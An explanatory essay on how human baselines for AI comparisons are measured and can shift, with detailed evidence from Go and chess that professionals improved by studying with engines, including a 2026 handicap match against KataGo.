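# How Human Experts Improve by Learning from AI, and What That Means for Forecasts and Oversight

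## What is a human baseline, and why might it move?

A human baseline is the measured performance of a group of people on a task. Researchers give an AI system the same problems and compare the scores. Most claims that a system has reached "human level" rely on such a comparison. The *crossover* is the date on which the AI score first exceeds a stated human baseline on a stated measure. Forecasters usually estimate it by extending a rising line for AI, drawing a flat line for humans, and reading off the date where the two meet.

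Treating human performance as a flat line is an assumption, and it is doubtful in some fields. Go and chess players now train with programs far stronger than any human, while a doctor or student who relies on AI may get worse at working without it. If human performance rises, AI will overtake it later than forecast, and if it falls, the crossover will come earlier. Estimating whether the shift is weeks or years requires evidence about particular skills, which is hard to interpret without a few distinctions.

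### Which humans?

Readers can check the forecast "AI will reach human level in 2028" only if it specifies whose performance counts, how much those people had practised, what tools and how much time they had, what incentive they had to try hard, and when they were measured. Each of these can change the measured human level considerably.

The choice of people matters most. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether AI can design machine-learning experiments as well as specialists do. They recruited 24 researchers experienced in the problems, paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, gave each 40 hours of computing on a single chip, and kept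 only the best human attempt on each of eight tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline, matching the experts with less than half the computing time. The baseline is demanding and unusually well described, but "expert" here means the best of about three people per task, which is some way short of the best in the world.

Many baselines are much looser. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers often test whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd-workers. A single average also hides how much people differ. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) count this among the main faults of current tests.

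Even a careful baseline depends on judgement calls. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a *time horizon* for each system, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people it timed as professionals with about five years' experience on average, who start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers would be faster, and that averaging the human times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen them by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data and found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error in the human times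 as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The time the horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variant. So the speed of AI progress on this measure is fairly secure, but the exact human level that a system has reached is much less certain.

Plain reporting can fix some of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and the conditions of the test. Developers should report the date alongside these details.

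### Frozen, live and assisted baselines

Researchers measure a *frozen* baseline once and reuse it for later AI systems. They measure a *live* baseline again at the same time as the systems they compare it with. Both usually measure *unaided* performance, which is what people achieve without AI help during the task. An *assisted* baseline measures what people achieve with that help.

An invented example shows how far the three baselines can diverge. In 2024, fifty plant pathologists working unaided identify the disease in an average of 72 out of 100 crop photographs. In 2027, an AI system identifies 80. Researchers then test fifty comparable pathologists, who have spent three years checking their own diagnoses against software, on new photographs of the same difficulty. They average 80 unaided and 87 with the software. A headline could accurately report that the system is eight points ahead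 of pathologists (the frozen baseline), level with them (the live baseline) or seven points behind them (the assisted baseline).

In practice, researchers mostly use the frozen figure because testing people is slow and expensive. Having two specialists do each of fifty 32-hour tasks means paying for 3,200 hours of work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes a typical comparison between a human expert score from 2023 and the 87.7% that OpenAI's o3 model reached in December 2024 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Specialists average about 70% on the hardest part of that set, according to Romero and colleagues. Reusing the 2023 score probably did little harm over so short a gap. But researchers also reuse old scores over longer gaps and in fields where people have more reason to change, such as forecasting, where the benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with human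 forecasters.

Assisted baselines are rarer, and they go out of date quickly because the result depends on the AI as well as the person. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. When the baseline is people using the same AI system that is being tested, crossover means the people are adding nothing on that measure, because the system scores as high alone.

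A human baseline can include AI assistance, either by design or by accident. Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant an AI coder to run the experiments but forbade AI help in designing them, so their experts were unaided in the one skill being tested. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) takes its human times from the five fastest solvers of each puzzle published on a mathematics site between May 2025 and April 2026, and warns that some of those solvers may have used AI. Anyone who wants to measure unaided human performance today has to supervise the participants.

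### Four things that can move a baseline

People can learn from machines. A player who reviews a lost game with an engine (a program that plays and evaluates a board game) gets immediate correction on every move from a teacher stronger than any available human. This is why the human chess record is probably higher than it would be without chess programs, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes.

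A human baseline can also move because the community of practice, meaning the people who practise a skill, compete at it and pass on what they learn, grows or becomes better connected. The best of ten thousand players will usually beat the best of a hundred, even if the average player is no better, and good ideas spread further when players can see each other's games. These effects are hard to separate from the effect of machine teaching. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, point out that strong engines on home computers and internet access to chess knowledge reached players at about the same time, in the late 1990s. Both changes could have helped their example, Magnus Carlsen, who became the world's top player from Norway, a country with little chess history.

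Relying on machines can also lower the human baseline. *Deskilling* is a fall in unaided performance after a period of relying on a machine. It can happen while assisted performance rises, so a hospital or firm that records only assisted results may not notice.

Finally, the measurement can change while the people stay the same. The clearest example is ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids, works out the rule that transforms one into another, and applies it to a new grid. In an early study, human accuracy was 83.8% on 40 of the puzzles. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, then tested 1,729 people across all 800 puzzles and found accuracy of 76.2% on the 400 training puzzles and 64.2% on the 400 evaluation puzzles, which are harder. The scores were lower because the set of puzzles had changed, not because people had become worse at reasoning.

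The scoring rule matters just as much. The same people on the same evaluation puzzles averaged 47.8% with one attempt, 60.2% with two and 64.2% with three. If a puzzle counts as solved when any one of the ten or so people who tried it succeeded, the figure is 98.8%. Participants earned $10 each, plus a $1 bonus that depended on one randomly chosen puzzle, and about a quarter of the evaluation group left before the end. LeGris and colleagues estimate that the three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how the people who left would have done. The successor test, ARC-AGI-2, used a different standard. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that its makers kept a puzzle only if at least two people, out of the nine or ten who typically tried it, solved it within two attempts, so a panel can meet the standard on every puzzle even if no one on it could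 solve them all.

### What a rating can and cannot show

Chess looks like the place to escape these troubles, because it has kept numerical ratings for decades. The Elo system gives each player a number, from about 800 for a beginner to the record of 2882, which Carlsen reached in May 2014. Only the difference between two numbers has a meaning. If *D* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the player's expected score per game is

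1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Against an opponent rated 200 points higher, this comes to 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. The weaker player should collect 24 points from 100 games. After each game the system compares the actual score with the expected one and adjusts both ratings. If the weaker player wins, and the largest possible adjustment is 10 points, that player gains 10 × (1 − 0.24) = 7.6 points and the opponent loses 7.6.

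A rating measures a player's standing among current players. If every player improved overnight by the same amount, the differences between them would stay the same, as would their expected scores, so no rating would change. Average ratings do drift over the years as players enter and retire and federations change the rules, but this drift doesn't necessarily reflect changes in skill. Carlsen's 2014 record shows how far ahead of his contemporaries he was, but it can't by itself show that grandmasters played better in 2014 than in 1984.

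A fixed version of an engine would solve the problem of changing opponents, but it's too strong to be informative. Bilalić and colleagues put the engine Stockfish about 700 rating points above Carlsen, and over that gap the formula gives the human about 1.7 points per 100 games. (They quote a 99.9% chance of an engine win. That is too high, because the chance of winning can't exceed the engine's expected score, which is about 98%.) If the human gained 100 rating points, an enormous step at that level, the expected score would rise to only 3.1 points per 100 games, and it would take a very long match to notice the difference.

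### Judging moves by engine

The engine is more useful for evaluating human moves than for playing against. Records of old games survive, so a researcher can take a position from 1985, use a modern engine to find the best move, and measure how much worse the human's choice was. Repeating this over many games gives a measure called *decision quality*, which doesn't depend, at least not directly, on how strong the opposition was that year. Bilalić and colleagues evaluated 11.6 million moves this way, from games played between 1985 and 2021 by each year's top twenty players, top twenty juniors or top twenty seniors and their opponents.

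The traditional unit is the *centipawn*, a hundredth of the value of a pawn. The same centipawn loss can matter much more in some positions than in others. A player who loses 200 centipawns in a level position has blundered badly, but a player who is far ahead can lose as many and still win easily. Researchers therefore often convert the engine's evaluation into a chance of winning and measure how much each move lowers it. The first mistake might lower it by twenty percentage points and the second by one or two. A cruder measure is the share of the human's moves that match the engine's first choice.

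All of these measures can overstate how much modern players have improved, because those players train with engines. The share of identical moves is the worst affected. When two moves are equally good, a player who has learned to play like the engine will tend to choose the same one it does, and will score higher than a player from 1985 who chose the other, without playing any better. Counting the loss in winning chances removes most of this bias, since an equally good move doesn't reduce them, but a player who has learned the engine's errors still gets credit for them. Players can also learn long engine-approved openings by heart. Bilalić and colleagues dropped the first ten moves of every game for that reason, which helps, though top players' preparation often runs deeper.

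Playing like the engine also differs from beating people. From July 2018 to October 2020, Carlsen went a record 125 games without a loss against top-level opponents. During that period he often sacrificed material for long-term activity and named the AI program AlphaZero as an influence. His engine scores for 2018 and 2019 were among his best but below his peak of the early 2010s. A move that the engine rates slightly lower can still be the right one against a human who has to find the reply under time pressure.

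## Did Go players get better after AlphaGo, and by how much?

Professional Go players got better at the opening. Programs stronger than any human became free to download in 2017, and over the next few years the drop in winning chances from a professional's typical early move shrank by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. The evidence that professionals also improved later in the game is much weaker. It is also harder to say how much of the gain came from the programs, and how much it helps against a human opponent.

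In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. Until 2016 the best programs played like amateurs. That March, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, three games to none. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) reports that a few months later this version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, a successor that had learned only by playing itself. Under the Elo formula, a score of 89% corresponds to a rating gap of about 360 points.

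This history is unusually well suited to research on human learning. The machine arrived on a known date, and not because players demanded it, since DeepMind chose Go for its difficulty. Archives record the moves of most important games. Professionals are also not allowed to consult an engine during a match, so a change in their moves reflects a change in how they play unaided.

### Seventy years of professional moves

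Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Their judge was KataGo, an open-source engine, and they measured decision quality by the loss in winning chances. Their Decision Quality Index is

100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the human's move),

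with both win rates in percent. If KataGo's choice leaves a player with a 52% chance and the player's own choice leaves 49%, the move scores 97. A move as good as the engine's scores 100. They simulated 10,000 game patterns for every move, about 58 billion in all. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, because their earlier work had found most of the learning there, so their figures describe the opening and the first fights rather than whole games.

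The index moved comparatively little for 66 years, which surprised Shin and colleagues, and then climbed steadily after 2016–2017. Their yearly figures control for who was playing. The statistical model gives each player a personal average, and the figure for a year measures how far players stood above or below their own averages. If each generation had played openings better than the one before, but nobody had improved after turning professional, the personal averages would absorb all of that progress and the yearly line would still be flat. The figures therefore show that professionals did not improve much during their careers before 2016 and did afterwards. They do not show whether the professionals of 2015 played openings better than those of 1950.

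Some evidence suggests that Go players improved after AlphaGo. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes a replay of 300 years of games in which the human moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more often in more recent games. The match rate rose steeply from 2017, but it had been rising since long before then.

In the main regression, ordinary moves scored 0.598 percentage points higher after superhuman programs arrived than before. A gain of that size hardly matters on a single move, but it adds up over a game. Each player's losses raise the opponent's winning chance, so a player's winning chance after 60 moves is roughly the starting chance, minus that player's own losses, plus the opponent's. Each side has made 30 moves by then, so a player from after 2017 would lose about 30 × 0.6 = 18 points less than an otherwise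 identical player from before. If the two met in a game that began level, the newer player would have about a 68% chance of winning at that stage.

That 68%, however, is an estimate of the chance of winning if both sides played at the engine's level from then on. Professional games last 216 moves on average, and human players make plenty of mistakes in the 150 or so that remain, so a lead of this size matters less between people.

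### Were the new moves the better ones?

Shin and colleagues also measured whether players had become more original. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence never seen before in their records. If the first nine moves had occurred in some earlier game but the first ten had not, move 10 was the novel move. They subtracted its number from 60 to get a novelty score, which would be 50 in this example. A higher score means the game departed from recorded sequences earlier. The score drifted downward over the decades, because fewer early sequences remain untried as the archive grows, but it jumped after superhuman programs arrived.

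Before AI programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.608 points lower than comparable familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.598 points and novel moves by 1.113, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points.

That result is not enough to support the claim in the paper's title that AI improves decisions "by increasing novelty". By the paper's definition, each game has only one novel move, and in a 60-move opening the other 59 moves account for about 97% of the measured gain. An early novel move could still have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players then handled better, but the regression can't detect this. Shin and colleagues leave to future research whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

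### Did players simply memorise the engine's choices?

Memorising thousands of engine openings would raise a professional's score on the index without improving their judgement. Shin and colleagues ran five checks for this.

The first check for memorisation excluded every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining 60% improved by a similar amount. The second check covered later moves. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so a player can't be reciting a whole game from memory after that point. Move quality rose for moves 21 to 50 as well as for the first twenty. The third check covered cases where both players had followed the engine's preferred line until one of them left it. The reply to that first deviation falls outside any memorised best line, and these replies also improved.

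Two checks concerned novelty. Novel moves that differed from the engine's choice also came earlier in the game than before. Finally, Shin and colleagues had an engine play itself for 600,000 moves and slipped those games into the archive just before the programs' arrival, so that a human who copied one of those sequences would no longer count as original. The novelty trend hardly changed. (At 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves is only about 10,000 games, a small sample of what players could have seen at home.)

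These checks make it very unlikely that players were only reciting whole-board sequences, but they are less effective at ruling out memorised corner sequences, which are a more realistic possibility. Much of a Go opening consists of standard exchanges in the corners, some of them dozens of moves long, and a player can use a memorised exchange even when the whole-board position is new. A memorised move may also differ from KataGo's first choice, because the player learned it from an older engine or picked the engine's second suggestion. Players who study with engines also look up how to punish common deviations. Still, a professional who knows which corner sequence suits the rest of the board has gained real expertise, which in Go has always included knowing a large number of patterns.

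### Watching a machine win, and studying with one

The public first saw superhuman Go in March 2016, but players couldn't use AlphaGo themselves. DeepMind published games, including 50 that AlphaGo played against itself, and then retired it. An update in February 2017 made Leela the first superhuman engine that players could run at home, and Leela Zero followed in October. With these programs, a player could load a lost game, see the winning chance for each of several candidate moves, try an alternative and see how the engine would refute it.

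*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) uses the time between AlphaGo's debut and Leela Zero's release to examine which event mattered. It measures how far 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals, played from January 2014 to March 2020, fell short of Leela Zero's moves. The shortfall barely changed after AlphaGo's debut but dropped clearly after Leela Zero's release. The drop was confined to about the first 50 moves of a game. For moves 51 to 140, the shortfall was about the same before and after the release.

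The researchers conclude that people learn from an AI's "reasoning process" and not from its actions alone. The timing of the improvement fits this conclusion, but "reasoning" overstates what these programs show. Leela Zero gives numbers and likely continuations without explaining why one move is better than another. It also gives players unlimited feedback on their own games, whereas AlphaGo left a modest collection of games between others. Any of these differences could explain why watching AlphaGo helped so little, and the data can't separate them. Whatever the explanation, professionals saw the best Go ever played and discussed it for months, but improved only when they could query a program about positions themselves.

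To test whether access was the cause, Shin, Kim and Kim used South Korea's compulsory military service. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. While serving, professional players spend most of their time on base, can enter at most one tournament a month, and have neither the time nor the computers for serious engine study. The comparison group was players who were serving when the programs appeared and went without them for at least six months. Everyone else was in the group with access. The researchers compared how much each group's average shortfall had changed.

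Between AlphaGo's debut and the release of open-source engines, the group with access improved by 0.076 points per move more than the soldiers, with a standard error of 0.133, so the difference is not distinguishable from zero. After the open-source engines came out, the difference was 0.278 points, with a standard error of 0.094. Bilalić and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that AI drove the improvement.

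The design is clever, but conscripts lose regular tournaments, study groups and contact with stronger players as well as the engine. To address this, Shin, Kim and Kim repeated the comparison for players who served in 2015, before any superhuman program existed. They found no significant effect of service (an estimate of 0.081 points, with a standard error of 0.090). The 95% interval is about −0.10 to 0.26. If the coefficient measures how much service hurts a player, the upper end is nearly as large as the effect that the engines are supposed to explain, so the check is reassuring but not decisive. It also can't account for soldiers later missing conversations in which colleagues who had studied with an engine could pass on what they learned.

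Other features of the design would make the engines look less useful than they were. Conscripts get short leave every other month and could catch up a little then. They are also all young men, and young players gain the most from engines, so the older players in the group with access would have lowered that group's average improvement.

### Who improved, and in which part of the game

A separate team found an improvement of about the same size. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also used Leela Zero to evaluate moves. They analysed the first thirty moves of 24,973 professional games played by 1,241 players from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, the average move's estimated win probability was 2.47 percentage points below that of the engine's best move. Afterwards, the gap was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about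 30%. Over a player's fifteen moves in that part of the game, this adds up to about 11 percentage points.

The gain built up gradually, as one would expect from study. Quality was rising by 0.007 points per quarter before the release, and afterward that rate was higher by 0.116 points per quarter, so the improvement was only about 0.2 points in the first quarter and reached roughly 1.3 by the end of 2019. Choi and colleagues find that the rise began soon after the Leela update, some months earlier than the Korean data suggest. But in their data, too, quality stayed flat through the eleven months when professionals could look at AlphaGo's games but had no engine to use.

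Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move than older ones. When Choi and colleagues split the players into three age groups, the youngest group gained 0.34 points more than the oldest, and the middle group gained 0.25 more than the oldest. Skill mattered less than age. Players in the top tenth cut their shortfall by up to 44.8% and those in the bottom two tenths by up to 49.3%, so the engines helped even the best players considerably, while weaker professionals caught up slightly.

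Players also made about a third fewer blunders, meaning moves that lowered their chance of winning by ten or more percentage points, and the largest mistake in a game became 22% smaller. A change in fashion is unlikely to explain this, because a difference in taste between an engine and a human would rarely produce a ten-point disagreement.

The benefit fades quickly as the game goes on. Young players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 over the first 180. These averages imply an extra gain of about 6 points (30 × 0.203) in the first 30 moves and 9 points (180 × 0.050) over all 180. The remaining 150 moves therefore account for about 3 points, or 0.02 per move, about a tenth of the gain per move in the opening.

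Choi and colleagues think players have the most to learn in the opening, because the board is nearly empty and players used to rely on convention there. Shin, Kim and Kim point out that human moves differ most from the engine's in the middle game, where there should be the most room to improve. They suspect that middle-game positions are too complicated and too different from each other for lessons from one to apply to another. Both accounts could be true, since a player who studies an opening tonight may use it next week but won't see the same middle-game position again.

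### Could something else explain the rise?

All of these studies rely on one change in one game at one time, so anything else that altered professional Go around 2017 would produce the same shift in the trend. Comparisons between groups make other explanations less likely, because those explanations would also have to account for why the young improved more than the old, civilians more than soldiers, and Chinese and Korean players more than Japanese ones. Choi and colleagues say that Japanese players had less exposure to the engines. As a sign of this, they note that Google searches for AlphaGo scored 4 in Japan, compared with 100 in China and 92 in South Korea.

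They also checked whether any computer opponent would improve human play. Professional play didn't improve after a new version of Crazy Stone, a much weaker program, came out in 2015. So extra practice against a machine is not enough, at least when the machine is far below the player's own level.

The engines probably caused most of the measured gain, since it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of these comparisons. But none of the comparisons isolates the effect of engines. Young players differ from old ones in other ways too, and nobody recorded who trained with a program or for how long.

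A more awkward problem is that researchers score professionals with Leela Zero and KataGo, the same programs the professionals train with. Both programs learned in much the same way, by playing themselves, so they may share habits and errors that players can pick up. The score directly rewards engine-like play, as an incident from 2020 shows. A 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online tournament game and later confessed. Shin, Kim and Kim found that her average shortfall in that game was 1.02 points, against 2.35 in her other 51 games. The measure should reflect such help, but a low shortfall alone doesn't show whether a player has borrowed the engine's moves or come to understand the game better.

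Results of games between humans provide a measure of improvement that doesn't depend on the engine's evaluations. In the Korean data, winners' errors averaged 3.43 points per move, compared with 3.88 for losers. A more useful test is whether the players who improved most by the engine's measure also began to win more. Choi and colleagues found that young players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. With controls for rank and other factors, the gain attributable to the later period was 2.4 percentage points.

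However, opening quality explains only about a fifth of that, or less than half a percentage point. The young players' measured advantage of 0.2 percentage points per move over fifteen moves should have been worth about three percentage points. The calculation is rough, because one game's opening is a noisy sign of a player's skill. But it suggests that a large gain in the opening, as measured by an engine, shrinks a lot by the time two humans have played another 180 moves.

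### A change of style that settled down

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines how the games changed, leaving aside whether they got better. The researchers measure what they call strategic tension, meaning how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. They use KataGo to predict who will end up owning each point, then place a stone at random and record how the predictions shift. Two groups of stones whose prospects shift together get a strong link, which weakens with distance. The researchers link contested empty areas to groups in the same way. The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links, which grows when many parts of the board depend on each other at once.

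In games between top professionals from 1980 to 2026, tension stayed fairly level until about 2008, then rose to a peak in 2016–2019 and levelled off above its earlier value. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from AI and link its start to early programs such as Crazy Stone.

The later part of that story is plausible, but the start is not. Choi and colleagues put Crazy Stone below 2,000 on the Elo scale and the best humans at around 3,800. With a gap of 1,800 points, the program should win about three games in 100,000, so professionals had little reason to copy it. Something else must have started the change, possibly the internet, which was already giving players in different countries access to each other's games. The sample has only about 150 games for each four-year period, so the long rise is more certain than the exact shape of the peak.

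Higher tension does not mean better play either. Among amateurs, tension falls as skill increases, because beginners fight over everything and create a tangle of weak groups. The measure does show that modern professionals, like engines, leave more of the board unsettled than their predecessors did, and that they find the resulting positions difficult to handle. In positions where either side could still win, professionals since 2016 have made almost no serious errors in the first 40 moves. They make serious errors on 5 to 10% of moves between moves 80 and 150, and on nearly 15% by moves 170 to 190. Their average across all stages is 4.4%, compared with 2.1% for programs in computer tournaments. Like the move-quality studies, these figures show that humans have nearly caught up with engines in the opening, which they can prepare at home.

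*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines the first moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The arrival of superhuman programs changed people's choice of openings only modestly and briefly. The early 20th century had produced a much bigger burst of new ideas. In recent years variety has declined, as many small circles of players have merged into a few large ones.

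The two studies measure different things, so this result need not contradict the jump in novelty that Shin and colleagues found. Beheim concentrates on the first two moves, where few sensible options exist, while more than half of the novel moves in the other study fall somewhere before move 10. Players can also abandon old sequences early and still all choose the same new moves. In an older example from Beheim, professionals soon stopped playing a popular eighth move with a respectable record after the great player Go Seigen criticised it in 1996. Deference to a strong authority can change what everyone plays within months, whether or not anyone's judgement has improved. A shared teacher may therefore raise the average standard of play while narrowing the range of ideas among players.

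### Two stones against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked player in the world, won two of three games against KataGo. He began every game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, which made the result possible. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026), omits the handicap.

Shin Jin-seo lost the first game against KataGo on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, Segye Ilbo). He won the second on 19 July by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) called it the first victory over KataGo in an official game, handicap games included. He won the deciding game two days later by 11.5 points.

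The terms favoured the human in other ways as well. A match report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), says that Shin Jin-seo had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while its opponent was thinking. DoNews, in *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, gives the hardware as four RTX 3090 graphics cards, which is a strong home computer rather than a data centre. (DoNews adds that an AI model generated its text, so that detail needs some caution.)

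The Guangzhou report values the two stones at about 17 points. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), puts the starting lead at 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning. Yet it also reports that most people in the Go world expected the human to lose the match, and that KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly from the same start. The 99% figure assumes that the player makes an engine's moves from there on, so it overstated the chances of the world's top-ranked player, for whom the match was roughly even.

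The final scores give a rough estimate of the gap. Shin Jin-seo started 17 to 18.5 points ahead and finished 4.5 ahead in the second game, so KataGo gained 12.5 to 14 points. It gained 5.5 to 7 in the third game and overcame the whole lead in the first. By this estimate, Shin would have lost all three games without the stones. The estimate is imperfect because a player who is ahead gives up points for safety, and Shin did so deliberately. In the second game, Shin planned to play out a long, well-known corner sequence early, leaving KataGo less open space in which to catch up. In the third, Shin avoided fighting, took solid territory, and attacked only at move 80. The research would support this strategy of playing an opening learned from study, followed by as little middle game as possible.

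Shin Jin-seo's match doesn't show whether humans have closed the gap since 2016. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie played AlphaGo on even terms, so those matches provide no handicap to compare with, and AlphaGo was a different program on different hardware. KataGo's earlier two-stone wins are closer to a baseline, but they came against weaker professionals than Shin and perhaps under other time limits. The match also had only three games, and a score of two out of three is statistically compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from about 10% to 99%. Handicap games could still be a useful way to measure human progress, though so far there has been only one match. If the same copy of KataGo, on the same machine, gave two stones to the leading professionals every year, the results would show whether they were improving.

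People had already beaten engines of this strength without handicap stones, mostly by exploiting a flaw in the engines rather than by playing better Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses. It found that KataGo fails to detect when a large group of stones that forms a ring is about to die. Any professional would have seen the danger. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, with no computer help during play. Engineers have since tried to fix the flaw by training engines on such positions, by repeated rounds of attack and defence, and by changing the type of neural network. Tseng and colleagues tested all three remedies in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some of the remedies stopped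 the original attack, but newly trained attack programs beat all of them.

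## Did the same happen in chess?

Chess players have improved since strong programs arrived, but no single year stands out as 2017 does in Go. Elite play improved gradually over decades. The clearest jump came around 1999 among players under 20, and the neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no visible effect on the world's best players. The causes are also harder to identify, because engines on home computers became strong just as the internet and game databases spread. One episode largely avoids that problem, because it began well before chess players had the internet.

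### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

The first home chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players could hardly get such machines until about 1989, partly because of a Western embargo on electronics. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this gap to estimate how the machines affected human play. It compares changes in performance, so it doesn't matter if Soviet players were stronger to begin with. The records of about 19,000 players from 1970 to 2000 show that Western players gained on Soviet players from 1977 and lost that advantage once Soviet players had computers too, as we would expect if the computers helped.

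Access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating by only about 11 points on average, enough to score 51.6 points instead of 50 in 100 games against a previously equal opponent. The effect looks larger in games between Western and Soviet players, where access raised the chance of winning by six percentage points. Between evenly matched players, that equals about 21 rating points if the extra wins replaced draws and 42 if they replaced losses. Ratings may understate the improvement, because Western players who improved together took rating points from each other. Both estimates average over everyone who lived where computers were on sale, including players who never used one.

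Most of the benefit went to players who were weaker than the best machine on sale that year. The early models played like amateurs, so a master had little to learn from them. When Gaessler and Piezunka reran the analysis as if the machines had been 250 or 500 points stronger, the pattern weakened, as it should if their real strength mattered. Players in countries with few chess events also gained more. The benefit was about a quarter smaller where events were one standard deviation more common. Players with access to the machines also entered fewer tournaments, which suggests that the machines were replacing human practice partners.

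The early machines always opened the same way with White, so people practising against them mostly played White themselves. If this practice helped, players should have improved more with White than with Black. Western players' moves with White improved by a statistically significant amount, while the improvement with Black was about half as large and not significant. The difference between the two colours wasn't significant either, so this is only a hint.

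Training against a machine had a drawback. Computers of that era didn't make the careless mistakes that tired people make, and players who practised with them benefited slightly less when an opponent made them. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by about 32 percentage points for players without access to computers and by about 30 for those with it. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that computer-trained players did not learn to exploit human errors. That is too strong for a gap of 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.3. Players with access still won more often, whether or not the opponent had blundered.

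The study compares only two regions, Western Europe and the Soviet Union, which differed in many other ways in the 1980s. It calculates standard errors as if each player were a separate piece of evidence, although access differed only by region, so the 11-point estimate is less certain than those errors suggest. But a general economic or political explanation would also have to account for why the gains depended on whether a player was weaker than that year's machines. The study makes a good case that a machine can raise human skill without the internet, at least for people it can beat.

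### Four decades of elite moves

The most detailed evidence on elite players comes from Bilalić and colleagues, who scored 11.6 million moves with Stockfish. Their main measure is a player's accuracy in each game, where 100% means the player always chose the engine's preferred move. They averaged accuracy by year for the top twenty players, the top twenty under 20 and the top twenty over 65.

In the fitted curve for the top players, accuracy stayed level from 1985 until the mid-to-late 1990s, rose until the early 2010s, levelled off and then fell slightly. From 1995 to 2010, the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose by only around 2%. This is a less even pattern than the abstract describes, which is that decisions "mostly improved steadily over four decades".

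Players' accuracy rose along with the strength of the best engine they could buy or download. The correlation between the two was 0.75 for the top players, 0.57 for juniors and 0.52 for seniors. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over the same 37 years will correlate. The number of homes with an internet connection would probably correlate with accuracy about as strongly.

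A sudden change would be better evidence, and Bilalić and colleagues looked for one with a change-point analysis. They fitted eleven models to the yearly scores, some with a constant level or a steady slope and others with one or two jumps at dates estimated from the data. They compared the models by leaving out one data point at a time and checking how well each model predicted it from the rest. The best model had a single jump followed by a slope, with both the date and the slope differing between the three groups. It predicted better than the second-best model by 4.3 standard errors. It was also the best model when they fitted it to games with White and used it to predict the same players' games with Black.

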